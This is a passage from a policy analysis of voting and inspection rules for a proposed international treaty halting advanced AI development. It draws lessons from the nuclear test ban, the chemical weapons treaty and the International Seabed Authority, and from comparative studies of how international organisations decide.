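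Many non-leading states also worried about the evidence behind inspection requests. Few had spy satellites, so they feared that a handful of governments would make accusations nobody else could check. China and Pakistan wanted to exclude national intelligence altogether. The Americans called this a treaty-breaking issue, since their agencies would not vouch for a treaty that ignored the intelligence they had gathered.

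Australia and Iran each suggested tying the voting rule to the evidence behind an inspection request. Under the Australian draft, a request based on the treaty's monitoring network would have gone ahead unless two thirds of the council objected. A request based only on national intelligence would have needed two thirds in favour. Iran would have limited requests to evidence from the network, but required three quarters of the council to stop the first phase of an inspection. The final treaty accepts both kinds of evidence and applies the same threshold to both.

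Their idea may suit an AI halt better than it suited the test ban. If a chip registry or a power meter showed something wrong, every member could examine the same data, so it would be reasonable for an inspection to go ahead unless members voted to stop it. An inspection based on American or Chinese intercepts could need their approval first. But the most dangerous violations would probably involve unregistered chips, and intelligence might be the only evidence of them.

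In May 1996 the chairman of the talks, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, proposed that inspections require approval by a simple majority, or 26 votes. The United States was willing to accept this, and Britain, France and Russia would accept three fifths. China insisted that an inspection was a matter of substance, which elsewhere in the treaty requires two thirds, or 34 votes. In August, after China had made clear that it would not sign otherwise, the United States and China settled on 30.

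By then Ramaker had declared the negotiations over. He had refused to reopen the text for 13 non-aligned states that wanted stronger language on disarmament, but he accepted the change to the inspection rule and listed it as "procedural". The Acronym Institute calls this the only substantive amendment made after his June text. Two powerful rivals had agreed on the change between themselves when it was too late for other states to amend the text. Non-leading states negotiating a halt to advanced AI development would have reason to settle the inspection rule early and to make their support for the rest of the treaty depend on it.

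China signed the chemical treaty in 1993 and ratified it in April 1997, accepting that an inspection would go ahead unless members voted to stop it. Only months before ratifying, it had refused to let a simple majority approve nuclear inspections. It evidently objected less to the voting rule than to having inspectors near its nuclear test sites. Both leading states may well consider frontier data centres just as sensitive.

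### A strong rule that nobody has used

No member requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the chemical weapons treaty took effect, and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The United States never asked for one, even though it repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty. In its March 2026 *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the UK government accused Russia of "habitual use of prohibited chemicals".

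After a chlorine attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites, firing 76 missiles at the Barzah research centre alone. OPCW inspectors had visited Barzah five months earlier and seen nothing that broke the rules. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) argues that if the governments had enough evidence to choose targets, they also had enough to request an inspection.

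There are several plausible explanations for the disuse of these inspections. Members disagree about whether an accuser must first try consultation. Mathews, writing about the treaty's first review conference in 2003, reported that Britain would not wait in an urgent case, while China and the Non-Aligned Movement wanted inspections only "as a last resort". He thought the text clearly allows a request without prior consultation, but the conference could not agree and repeated the treaty's wording. He also reported that the United States had resolved many of its concerns privately, often with great success, which may explain some of the disuse.

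An accuser also takes a risk, because it has to submit the information behind its suspicion, which could expose an intelligence source, and the accused can claim to be innocent if inspectors find nothing. Greengarden quotes Laura Holgate, a former American official, who made a similar point about investigations of alleged attacks in Syria. She said a team that found nothing would have helped Russia discredit the OPCW.

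The accused state can also reduce the chance that inspectors find anything. It may propose a different boundary for the site within 24 hours of their arrival, and by Greengarden's account its proposed boundary becomes final if 72 more hours of talks at the site fail. It may remove sensitive papers and cover equipment. A chemical plant may still hold traces of its products after four days, but a developer could erase the records of a training run in minutes. A halt treaty would need to freeze the machines and their logs as soon as the accused state learned of the request.

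Some members have also not finished preparing for inspections. By May 2025, 51 had not named the airports or other points of entry that inspectors should use, and 49 had neither provided the required two-year visas nor confirmed that inspectors needed none.

In a book reviewed by NDU Press (2018), Busch and Pilat criticize the OPCW and the IAEA for not using all their inspection powers. The reviewer objects that the member states may not want the agencies to go further. For the OPCW, the reviewer's explanation is better, because only a member state can start a challenge inspection. The OPCW (2025) told its council in October that the treaty does not let the staff initiate any investigation.

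Members have used less confrontational missions in Syria, Britain, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia and Ukraine. These have produced useful findings, but many depended on an invitation or the host's cooperation. In November 2016, the council ordered two inspections a year at Barzah in Syria, with 28 votes in favour, four against and nine abstentions. Twenty-eight was the minimum for the required two-thirds majority of all 41 members. Syria then delayed the first visit until more than five weeks after it had received notice.

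The first American proposal for the test ban treaty would have avoided part of the problem by letting technical staff send inspectors unless the council stopped them. In a halt institution, staff could also choose some sites at random, so a visit would not amount to an accusation. Small states would benefit most, since they have the most to fear from accusing a leading state in public.

### Outvoting Russia and China over Syria

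The chemical treaty's full conference has acted more boldly than its members have individually. It seeks consensus on matters of substance. If that fails, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours, after which two thirds of those voting can decide, not counting abstentions. Governments that wanted action on Syria used this rule twice over the objections of Russia, China and Iran.

Until late 2017, a joint team from the UN and the OPCW could name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia ended the team's work by vetoing a new mandate in the Security Council. Britain and its allies then called a special session of the OPCW's conference of member states, where no state has a veto, and in June 2018 the members gave the OPCW's own staff the power to identify those responsible. The resulting investigation team had issued its fifth report by early 2026, according to an OPCW document list.

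| Decision | For–against | Needed | Share of all 193 members in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to name culprits, June 2018 | 82–24 | 71 | 42% |
| Suspension of Syria's rights, April 2021 | 87–15, with 34 abstaining | 68 | 45% |

Both decisions passed comfortably, although neither had the support of half the membership. The second took away Syria's vote and its right to hold office, as FDD (2025), an American think tank, notes. The organisation could not expel Syria, because the treaty does not allow expulsion. The same rule would be sensible for a halt, since an expelled state would be free of the limits and inspections that still apply to a state that has only lost its vote.

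The suspension did little to change the government's behaviour. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, reports that members tried without success for a decade to bring Syria into compliance. After rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad, a new government promised full cooperation in 2025, and by June OPCW teams had visited nine sites.

These votes are better evidence for majority rule than the IAEA's votes on Iran in one respect, because the members created a new investigative power as well as judging a case. But Syria was a weak state with powerful allies. The conference has not tested whether 87 governments would vote to suspend the United States or China, and losing its voting rights would hurt either country less than losing that country's cooperation would hurt the other members.

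### Entry into force as a hidden veto

The test ban council, with its 51 seats and its carefully bargained 30 votes, has never met. The treaty takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it, and since Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, nine have been missing:

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |
| Signed but did not ratify | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
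| Ratified, then withdrew ratification | Russia |

The nine missing states include both of today's leading AI states and Russia, which are three of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. Seven of the nine have nuclear weapons. Some 178 other states have ratified, but any one of the nine can keep the treaty from taking effect. A state can use this veto without holding a council seat or casting a vote.

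Monitoring stations already operate provisionally, and only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. American officials have said since 2019 that Russia has probably carried out very small secret tests, but inspections cannot begin yet because the council that would send inspectors does not exist.

Russia, Britain, China, Pakistan and Egypt insisted that all eight states then able to test nuclear weapons had to join the test ban treaty before it took effect. An early list of required states was made up of countries that would host certain monitoring facilities, so India withdrew its facilities. Jaap Ramaker, who chaired the negotiations, then switched to a list India could not leave, the members of the Conference on Disarmament that had nuclear reactors. India took this as coercion and blocked the treaty in Geneva.

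In June 1996 he had proposed that if the listed states had not all ratified within five years, the treaty could take effect about six months later for whichever states had ratified, provided there were at least 75. Any of these states could have called a conference to decide this, and two thirds would have had to agree. More than 75 had ratified by early 2002, so the treaty could have been in force for over twenty years. Russia and Britain rejected the proposal. It would not have bound the United States, China or India, but the members could have inspected one another and run the system without the holdouts.

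The chemical treaty worked much like this, since it took effect after any 65 states had ratified. The United States and China both ratified on 25 April 1997, four days before it entered into force. If they had stayed out, they could not have sat on the council and their citizens could not have served as inspectors, because both roles are reserved for members. Requiring a set number of ratifications makes states worry about what they will miss by joining late, whereas requiring ratification by named states lets any one of them delay the treaty for the rest.

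A halt treaty could not ignore the leading states in the same way. Neither would stop development while the other carried on, so each would probably insist that the main limits begin only when both had ratified. Requiring ratification by 42 more named states, as the test ban treaty does, would be a mistake. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea also had to ratify, each could demand concessions before the institution existed, and so could anyone able to put pressure on them. The middle-power plan avoids this by using economic and population thresholds, because no single country is indispensable to meeting both.

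Drafters could also bring the treaty into force in stages. Chip registration, inspections and the council could begin once a set number of states had joined, and the cap on training could follow once the United States and China had both ratified. Non-leading states would then have a working institution, with voting rules already in use, before the two leaders could ask to rewrite those rules.

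## The International Seabed Authority: separate chambers for different interests

The International Seabed Authority licenses mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. Governments first agreed on its rules in 1982, but most of the states able to mine stayed out because they thought the rules gave them too little say. In 1994 governments rewrote the rules so that states with different interests vote in separate chambers, each of which can block a decision. Almost all the advanced states then joined. The United States did not, and since 2025 it has been preparing to license mining in international waters by itself.

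### The plan of 1982

Lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt and other metals lie on parts of the deep Pacific floor. In the 1970s many governments expected companies to start collecting them soon. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a treaty covering almost every use of the oceans, declared these minerals the common heritage of mankind. Under the treaty, the Authority would license miners, share the revenue among its members and run its own mining company, the Enterprise. Members would pay for the Enterprise's first mine, private miners would have to transfer technology to it, and production limits would protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

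The Convention gave half the seats on a 36-member Council to states with particular interests, such as large consumers of the metals, but these groups had no separate vote. Depending on the subject, a decision needed a two-thirds majority, a three-quarters majority, or consensus. Wolfrum (1995), in *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex*, expected developing countries to hold 22 to 25 of the 36 seats, and 24 votes are enough for a two-thirds majority. A later review conference could also have changed the mining rules by a three-quarters majority, and the changes would have bound even states that objected.

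In April 1982 the negotiating conference adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. President Reagan pointed out that the 21 states that opposed it or abstained produced more than 60% of the world's output and paid more than 60% of contributions to the UN (Reagan Library, 1982). During that session, one delegate had warned of "an obvious risk of anarchy" in seabed mining if important states refused to ratify, according to the United Nations record. Another opposed any change to the Council's composition or decision-making, because it might upset 14 years of compromises.

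Reagan refused to sign the convention because he objected to the Council's decision-making, to amendments that could bind the United States without its approval, and to the compulsory transfer of technology. *The United States and the Law of the Sea After UNCLOS III* (Malone, 1983), by the chief American negotiator, shows that the disagreement was about more than votes. Malone called the redistribution of wealth through such bodies a "socialist concept" and refused to hand ocean resources to "large, inefficient international bureaucracies". Tommy Koh of Singapore, who presided over the conference, told The Multinational Monitor (1982) that ideological conservatives in Washington had defeated the pragmatic ones. Koh was hardly neutral, but Malone's article supports his account. Better voting rules alone would probably not have won over people who disliked the whole enterprise.

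The Americans also had an alternative. A 1980 law let them license their own companies, and in September 1982 they agreed with Britain, France and West Germany on how to resolve overlapping claims. In the end, nobody started mining. Reagan had conceded that demand for the metals did not yet justify it, so both sides could wait.

### What changed in 1994

By the early 1990s the Convention was close to taking effect without most of the states that could finance or carry out seabed mining. Four years of consultations at the UN produced a second treaty, which overrides the Convention wherever the two conflict. The Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) gives the text.

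| | 1982 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Most matters of substance in the Council | Two thirds or three quarters of the votes | Two thirds, provided no chamber opposes by majority |
| Who has a guaranteed seat | The largest consumer of the metals | The state with the largest economy in November 1994 |
| How members can change the treaty's mining rules | By three quarters at a review conference | Only with consensus in the Council |
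| Who sets general policy | The Assembly of all members | The Assembly together with the Council |
| How the Enterprise gets technology | Compulsory transfer | Purchase on commercial terms |

The second row guarantees the United States a seat if it ever joins, regardless of how its economy performs. Wolfrum compares this to permanent membership of the Security Council. Under the 1982 wording, the seat would by now have passed to China, which consumes far more metal. The chambers were also an American idea, which the Nixon administration outlined in 1970, according to UNCLOS Debate, a website about American ratification.

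Developing countries lost a good deal in the new treaty, which dropped the production limits, the duty to pay for the Enterprise's first mine, and the review conference. They had won the 1982 vote by a very large margin, but the win did little for them without the states that had the money and equipment to mine. Non-leading states that wrote a halt agreement by majority vote could face a similar renegotiation later, with much less time to conduct it.

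To take effect, the 1994 Agreement needed 40 states to join, including at least seven from a list of those that had already invested in exploring the seabed, and at least five of them had to be developed countries. This rule ensured that enough of the important states would take part, but unlike the test ban treaty, it did not make any one of them indispensable. The Agreement entered into force in July 1996.

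### How three opponents can defeat 33 supporters

The Council still has 36 members, whom the Assembly elects from five groups.

| Group | Seats | Who qualifies | Chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 4 | Members with over 2% of world consumption or net imports of the metals | Their own |
| Investors | 4 | Members among the eight that have invested most in seabed mining | Their own |
| Exporters | 4 | Major net exporters of the same metals, at least two of them developing countries | Their own |
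| Special interests | 6 | Developing countries that are, for example, populous, landlocked, islands or very poor | Developing countries |
| Regional seats | 18 | Any member, so as to balance the regions | Developing countries in theirs, the rest in none |

If all 36 members vote on closing part of the seabed to mining and 33 are in favour, the proposal can still fail. It fails if the three opponents are all investors, because they are a majority of the four investors, but it passes if they are one investor, one consumer and one exporter. It would pass even with 12 opponents if two sat in each of the small chambers and six in the developing chamber, because no chamber would have a majority against it and the remaining 24 votes are exactly two thirds.

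The developing countries' chamber is much larger, so blocking a decision there takes more votes. Wolfrum cites an American government estimate of about 11. Developed countries with regional seats have no chamber, so they can block a decision only as part of a group of 13, the number that prevents a two-thirds majority.

The rules also vary with the decision.

| Decision | Rule | Smallest group that can settle the matter |
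|---|---|---|
| Most matters of substance | Two thirds in favour, and no chamber opposed by majority | 3 members of a small chamber can block it |
| A mining plan that the Authority's experts recommend | Goes ahead unless two thirds, including a majority of every chamber, reject it | 2 members of a small chamber can save it |
| Mining regulations, sharing of revenue, treaty amendments | Consensus | Any member can block it |

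In the middle row, the Council votes on whether to reject the plan, which normally goes ahead if the Council does nothing for 60 days. Two of the four investors can protect the plan even if the other 34 members oppose it, because rejection needs a majority of the investors.

These rules make ordinary decisions difficult. If the developing chamber has 21 members, about 3.3% of all possible coalitions reach 24 votes, and the chambers rule out roughly a quarter of these. The remaining 2.5% can pass a decision, slightly below the share in the UN Security Council. Members must try to reach consensus before they vote, but the comparison gives an idea of how much protection the advanced states obtained.

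The guaranteed seat would put the United States in a chamber of four, where it would need two partners to block anything. Some Americans have overstated this power. Ken Adelman, who campaigned against the 1982 text for Reagan, later supported ratification partly because the seat meant the country "has veto power", according to UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. Accession to the Law of the Sea Convention*. The United States would have a veto of its own only where the rules require consensus. Those rules cover the mining regulations and, in practice, the budget, because a finance committee that works by consensus must first make a recommendation. The five largest contributors sit on that committee for as long as the Authority depends on members' contributions.

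### Who came in and who stayed out

By October 2007 the Convention had 155 parties, including every NATO member except Turkey and the United States. Most of these NATO members had waited for the 1994 Agreement before joining, according to the U.S. *Senate Executive Report 110-9*. Japan, South Korea, China and Russia joined in 1996 and 1997.

Evidence from Washington suggests that the American absence has a cause other than the lack of weighted voting, which is Forethought's explanation. The United States signed the Agreement on 29 July 1994, the day after its adoption, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate that October. *Senate Executive Report 108-10*, from 2004, states that the new rules "met the objections of the United States and other industrialized nations". The Senate's foreign relations committee recommended joining that year and again in 2007.

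Ratification, however, requires two thirds of the Senate, and in 2012 opponents gathered 34 senators, just enough to block it. Some objected to far more than mining. *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that Reagan had complaints beyond the seabed provisions. About a third of the Senate thus kept the United States out of the treaty, although presidents of both parties had accepted the Council's voting rules.

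This is discouraging for designers of a halt institution, because its voting rules cannot remove a veto created by a member's own constitution. A US president would need the same two-thirds vote in the Senate to ratify a halt treaty. Senators might object to foreign inspectors or to international bodies in general, and they would still have those objections if the United States were offered a better seat on the council.

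### The missing mining code

The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts but has never adopted regulations for commercial mining. Its members were still negotiating this mining code in July 2026. More than 40 governments, including Mexico, Brazil and the United Kingdom, support a moratorium until scientists know more about the environmental risks, according to a statement by the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group (*Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium*, 2026).

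The drafters of the 1994 agreement foresaw that one objector might delay the mining code. A member whose company intends to apply for a mining permit can ask the Council to finish the regulations within two years. If the Council misses that deadline, it must still consider an application and can approve it provisionally under the treaty's general terms. Wolfrum concluded that nobody could use the consensus rule to block mining permanently.

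Nauru, a Pacific island state, triggered the two-year deadline in 2021 on behalf of a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The deadline passed in 2023 without a code. Yet no company had applied to the Authority for permission to mine by October 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, so the safeguard remains untested.

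The Metals Company turned to the US government instead. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under the 1980 law. Companies have since sought or obtained American rights over a large part of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the main area of interest between Hawaii and Mexico. A Mongabay analysis republished by The Maritime Executive put these claims at about half the size of the areas already designated for mining there under the Authority. Some of the claims overlap with the Authority's existing contracts, and others with areas it holds in reserve to benefit developing countries.

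By September 2026 American regulators had certified The Metals Company's application for an exploration licence, the first such step since Trump took office. Conservation groups sued over it (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company expects a decision on that licence and on a commercial mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

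In November the government also awarded its first exploration leases in American federal waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction. A company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026). The sale added to the alarm abroad, and Seas At Risk called on Europe to take a stand in *US moves ahead with first deep-sea mining leases* (2026).

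### Did the chambers work?

One can read this history as a failure. The United States, whose objections did most to shape the new rules, never joined, and it may now approve mining in areas the Authority is supposed to control. Developing countries made lasting concessions and did not get American membership in return.

The chambers can also be called a success, since Germany, Japan, Britain and most other industrial countries joined once they had them. This seems a more accurate judgement of the voting rules, because those rules were not what kept the United States out. But the chambers were only part of the reason these countries joined. The same agreement removed compulsory technology transfer and the obligation to fund the Enterprise, and the end of the Cold War had made a market-based compromise easier to accept.

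A halt would have to meet a higher standard of success than the Authority, which could function for decades without the United States because nobody was mining. A halt would have no such leeway if a leading state stayed out. The seabed case is more encouraging about supply-chain states, since the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all accepted a system of this kind.

The mining code also bears on how a halt should end. Requiring consensus has helped keep commercial mining from starting under the Authority, and it would help keep a halt in place. But a company that wanted to mine found a government willing to bypass the Authority. A leading state might similarly have a reason to leave if no majority could ever loosen the halt.

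### Drawing chambers for a halt

A halt institution could have one chamber for states with frontier developers, one for supply-chain states, one for countries that host large data centres, and a larger one for all other states. This would give the supply-chain states a collective veto. It would also suit their mixed interests better than the Montreal Protocol's double majority of developed and developing countries.

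The wording of the voting rule would determine whether one leading state could block a decision. Suppose the developers' chamber contains only the United States and China. Under the Authority's ordinary rule, a decision fails if a majority of a chamber opposes it. One member out of two is not a majority, so the United States alone could not block an inspection in Texas. If the treaty instead required a majority in favour in every chamber, either country could block any decision.

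A halt treaty could use both versions. Inspections could go ahead unless a majority of every chamber voted to stop them, as with the Authority's mining plans, so a leading state suspected of cheating would need its rival's help to block one. Loosening the halt could require a majority in every chamber, so the two leading states could not resume development by themselves. But copying the mining rule for training runs would be a mistake, because a dangerous run could then begin if the council failed to act for 60 days.

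The choice of members for each chamber would decide many results in advance. If France and Canada joined the United States and China in a developers' chamber of four, three votes would be enough to block a decision. The United States could reach three with its allies, while China would need the support of the United States or at least one of those allies. If India and the United Arab Emirates had those seats instead, neither leader could count on a majority. In a suppliers' chamber of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, every member would be an American ally, and any three could block a penalty against the United States. China could reasonably demand a seat there as a major supplier of the minerals that chipmakers use.

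The Authority's definitions left plenty of room for such disputes. Wolfrum pointed out that it is unclear whether the 2% test for consumers applies to each metal or to an average of all of them, and that the treaty never defines a "major" exporter. The Assembly has to settle these questions by drawing up lists before each election. A state that fits several groups can represent only one. South Korea, which supplies memory chips and also trains its own models, would have to make that choice in a halt institution, and its vote might count for more in one chamber than in the other. Governments negotiating a halt would therefore need to agree on the criteria, and on who applies them, before they could know how much influence any number of seats would give them.

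## What surveys and comparisons of many organisations show about voting rules

The Seabed Authority, the Montreal Protocol and the IAEA each grew out of one negotiation about one subject, so a lesson from any of them might only reflect its particular history. Some researchers have instead compared voting rules across many organisations, and others have asked officials and ordinary people which rules they would trust.

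### Which rules states choose

Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, collected the original voting rules of 266 organisations that states founded between 1944 and 2005. About 44% used majority rule with equal votes, 35% required unanimity or consensus, and 18% gave some members more votes than others. The founders of the remaining few left the choice for later.

They also estimated how an organisation's subject and membership change the likelihood of each rule.

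| Feature of the organisation | Rule it makes more likely | Increase in probability |
|---|---|---|
| It is a bank or fund | Weighted votes | 76 percentage points |
| It deals with international security | Unanimity | 48 points |
| It deals with other economic matters | Unanimity | 36 points |
| It regulates a single commodity, such as oil | Weighted votes | 30 points |
| A major power is among the founders | Weighted votes | 8 points |

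Organisations with more founding members are also less likely to require unanimity. For an organisation with none of these features, the estimated probability of a unanimity rule is about 50% with five founders and 25% with fifteen. With more than forty, it is close to zero, and majority rule is more than 90% likely. How democratic the founders are makes no clear difference. Tallberg and Vikberg (2025), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, similarly found that the mix of democracies and autocracies is related to design only in general-purpose organisations, whereas a halt institution would have a single task.

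These patterns favour different voting rules for a halt. A halt would concern security, which favours unanimity. It would need almost every state to take part, which favours majority rule, and the two leading states in particular, which favours weighted votes. The supply-chain states may most resemble the largest producers in a commodity organisation. The organisation can achieve little without those producers, so they can bargain for extra votes. Australia obtained a unanimity rule instead in the International Bauxite Association. It was the only developed country among the founders and feared that the others would outvote it, so they accepted the rule to get it to join.

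The data cover the rules that founders agreed to, which did not necessarily work. They also omit much of what would matter most in a halt, because Blake and Payton recorded only the rule that each organisation's highest body uses for ordinary decisions of substance. A council's rule for ordering an inspection would not appear, and the Montreal Protocol's double majority would presumably fall into the same category as the UN General Assembly's simple majority. Half of the organisations had fewer than ten founding members, so there are few close precedents for a security body with 190 members.

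Counting formal rules can also mislead because many organisations rarely vote. Gould (2016) examines why consensus has become more common, and one suggested reason is that democratic governments like to bargain out of public view. But "consensus" can mean different things. At the IMF and the World Bank, according to Malis, Rosendorff and Smith in *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations*, the chair announces a consensus once the directors who support a proposal have enough weighted votes to pass it. A small state at the IMF therefore does not have the kind of veto that Pakistan has in the Conference on Disarmament, although both bodies say they work by consensus.

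### Whether majority rule produces more decisions

Unanimity can cause delay even among allies in an emergency. In March 2011, Turkey blocked NATO's planning for operations in Libya because France wanted to keep political control of the campaign outside the alliance. NATO took command only at the end of that month.

The broadest test of whether this is typical covers tens of thousands of decisions by 30 organisations between 1980 and 2011. It compares the number of decisions an organisation took each year with that organisation's own earlier average. This avoids comparing the European Union, which takes hundreds of decisions a year, with the International Whaling Commission, which takes about a dozen.

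Organisations that relied more on majority voting increased their output more over the long run. When the European Union extended majority voting in 2009, for example, the statistical model predicted a rise of 0.05 in its index of output. The actual rise from 2010 to 2011 was 0.04, or about 120 more decisions. The result is fairly fragile, because it is no longer statistically significant without controls for events that affected all organisations in a given year, or without controls for lasting differences between organisations.

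The short-term results are also less encouraging for a body that plans to start with consensus and relax it later. More majority voting soon raised output in organisations that already used it widely, such as the African Union in 2004. But output fell after a similar reform in organisations where consensus dominated, such as the Arab Maghreb Union in 1991. Members who are used to having a veto may need time to accept losing votes.

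The number of decisions a council makes is a poor measure of whether a halt is working. If technical staff inspected declared data centres without a vote, or a challenge inspection went ahead because the council did not stop it, the count would be zero even though the institution had done its job. The count would be high if the council passed fifty resolutions asking a violator to cooperate, even if the violator ignored them.

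Officials' opinions also favour majority rule. Panke, Polat and Hohlstein surveyed people who work at international organisations, and Forethought reports that respondents thought organisations with consensus rules were worse at solving problems. They rated regional organisations, and those where diplomats really debate, higher on problem-solving and legitimacy. Forethought lists no link between consensus and perceived legitimacy. If there is none, an organisation might give up consensus without losing much trust among the people who work with it.

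But the finding about problem-solving could arise even if voting rules had no effect at all, because states tend to demand a veto on the subjects where they disagree most. Suppose that 50 organisations have hard problems and solve 30% of them, while another 50 have easy problems and solve 70%, whatever their rules. If 40 of the first group and 10 of the second use consensus, the results look like this:

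| Rule | Organisations with hard problems | Organisations with easy problems | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 40 | 10 | 38% |
| Majority | 10 | 40 | 62% |

Majority rule appears to add 24 percentage points, but all of the difference comes from the problems the organisations deal with. Blake and Payton's figures make this a serious possibility, since they show that security organisations are much more likely to choose unanimity. The study of 30 organisations follows each one over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between them. But governments that are getting on well may still agree to more majority voting and also pass more decisions, without the first causing the second.

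The two kinds of evidence conflict on whether independent staff help. Panke and her co-authors' respondents thought that independent secretariats helped to solve problems, but in the study of 30 organisations, members made fewer decisions where independent bodies had more authority. A further test did not support the obvious explanation, that staff were making the decisions themselves. Perhaps members spend time supervising staff they do not fully trust, or perhaps people who work in and around secretariats overrate their usefulness. The chemical weapons treaty gives a better reason to let staff start inspections under a halt than either of these averages does, because its members have never requested a challenge inspection.

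### Who pays and who benefits

Voting rules may also affect who receives an organisation's money. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (Druschke and Nievas, 2026) compiles data on contributions, votes and spending for more than 60 organisations from 1920 to 2024. It concludes that where larger contributions bring more votes, rich countries gain control cheaply and steer money towards countries friendly to them.

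They estimate that 1% of the IMF's votes costs the poorest fifth of countries about 26 times as much, as a share of their economies, as it costs the richest fifth. Part of this gap arises because an additional vote has the same price for every member, so it takes a larger share of a small economy, and poor countries tend to have small economies. By the same measure, Luxembourg pays far more than India. The figure is still relevant to a halt institution that sold votes for contributions, because most non-leading states would find the votes expensive.

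The figures on lending are more troubling. Druschke and Nievas count a developing country as aligned with the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, if it is in the top quarter by number of recent cooperation agreements with its members.

| Lender | Share of funds that went to G7-aligned countries | Their share of the developing world's people | Their share of its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank's main lending arm | About 70% | 52% | 48% |
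| IMF | 67% | 6% | 3% |

Only about 20% of United Nations spending went to countries aligned with the five permanent members of the Security Council, which was much closer to those countries' share of population and output. The comparison with the Fund is imperfect because the five include Russia and China, and because much UN spending is aid rather than lending. The Fund also makes very large loans to a few countries in crisis, which can change its percentage considerably.

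Druschke and Nievas checked whether lending changed after elections that brought in governments with different alignments. The association held up, but they caution against reading it as strictly causal. In a WID.world summary, *The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026), they nevertheless recommend dropping formulas that weight votes by GDP and so favour rich countries.

A halt institution would lend little or nothing, but it would still have favours to give. A leading state with most of the votes could offer its friends the best permitted models and early approval for their data centres, and send inspectors mainly to its rivals' allies. The lending data make this fear reasonable. They also suggest fixing such benefits by rule in the treaty, so that the council has less to hand out, however the votes are divided.

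Other members may nevertheless have reason to give a leading state extra votes. In a formal model by Malis and colleagues, the staff of a lending organisation propose projects, and a powerful state and the other members approve or reject them. The other members do best when the powerful state has a large but limited share of the votes. The staff become reluctant to propose projects if that state has too few votes, and the other members gain too little to stay if it has too many.

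In the model, a powerful state's votes also become less valuable to it as the staff become more expert, because the other members follow the staff's advice more readily. Beyond a certain point, the powerful state prefers to leave. Something similar could happen if the council trusted a halt's inspectors so much that it always accepted their findings. But the model has one powerful state, not two rivals, and in its main version that state cares only about political gain. A leading state that feared superintelligence would have more reason to tolerate good inspectors.

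### What officials think makes states comply

Experiments avoid some of the problems of comparing existing organisations because researchers assign the rules at random. In *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?*, Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk (2024) described an imaginary organisation to 978 officials from 35 real ones, including the IAEA, NATO and the IMF. They randomly varied four of its features and asked the officials whether members would comply with its rules. The officials answered on a scale from −2 (would not comply) to 2 (would fully comply), with "don't know" at zero.

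| Change to the imaginary organisation | Effect on expected compliance |
|---|---|
| It can impose economic sanctions instead of only naming and shaming | +0.17 |
| All members can take part in decisions, instead of a few powerful ones dominating | +0.15 |
| It uses inspections and other sources, instead of only members' own reports | +0.08, not statistically significant |
| Outside experts help to produce its research | +0.06, not statistically significant |

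The first two effects are real but small. Opening up decisions had about the same effect as persuading seven officials in 100 to move from "barely comply" to "comply", a step of two points. This effect is less certain when the analysis leaves out the officials who answered "don't know".

The finding supports giving non-leading states a part in decisions, but it does not show that they need equal votes. The officials read only that all members had "an opportunity to participate", which could describe a weighted vote or a shared council seat. Even MIRI's offer of debate without a vote might qualify, though two powerful members would dominate in that design.

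The weak result for inspections should not worry the designers of a halt much. The officials judged an organisation with no specified subject, and inspections are most useful where cheating is tempting and easy to hide. Only 8.4% of invited officials replied to the survey, and they were predicting what governments would do. Respondents who worked in security organisations were more pessimistic than those in any other field, with 45% expecting members to comply barely or not at all.

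### What the public cares about

In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) tested how ordinary people respond to an organisation's rules and results. In late 2016 they surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some read a favourable sentence about the UN or the IMF, for example that it held its meetings in public, and others read nothing. All then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10, the study's measure of sociological legitimacy.

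| What the sentence described | Type | Increase in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | Result | 0.53 |
| Efficient decisions | Procedure | 0.46 |
| Open decision-making | Procedure | 0.43 |
| Benefits shared equally | Result | 0.38 |
| Problems solved effectively | Result | 0.37 |
| An equal say for members | Procedure | 0.26 |

All six sentences raised confidence, so people care about both procedures and results. The sentence about an equal say had the smallest effect, about half that of the largest, and the effect was not statistically significant for any of the three subjects taken separately. For the UN's work on military conflict, the subject closest to a halt, only the sentences about open decision-making and effects on democracy made a clear difference. No sentence made a clear difference for climate change.

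People may still care about unequal votes. The respondents read only that members had an equal say, never that they lacked one, and people usually react more strongly to bad news than to good. Some may not have believed that IMF members had an equal say. Dellmuth and colleagues also cite a study by Tana Johnson which found that organisations seem less legitimate when they give states such as the United States and Russia a special say. A halt council with two vetoes would be an extreme case of giving some states a special say.

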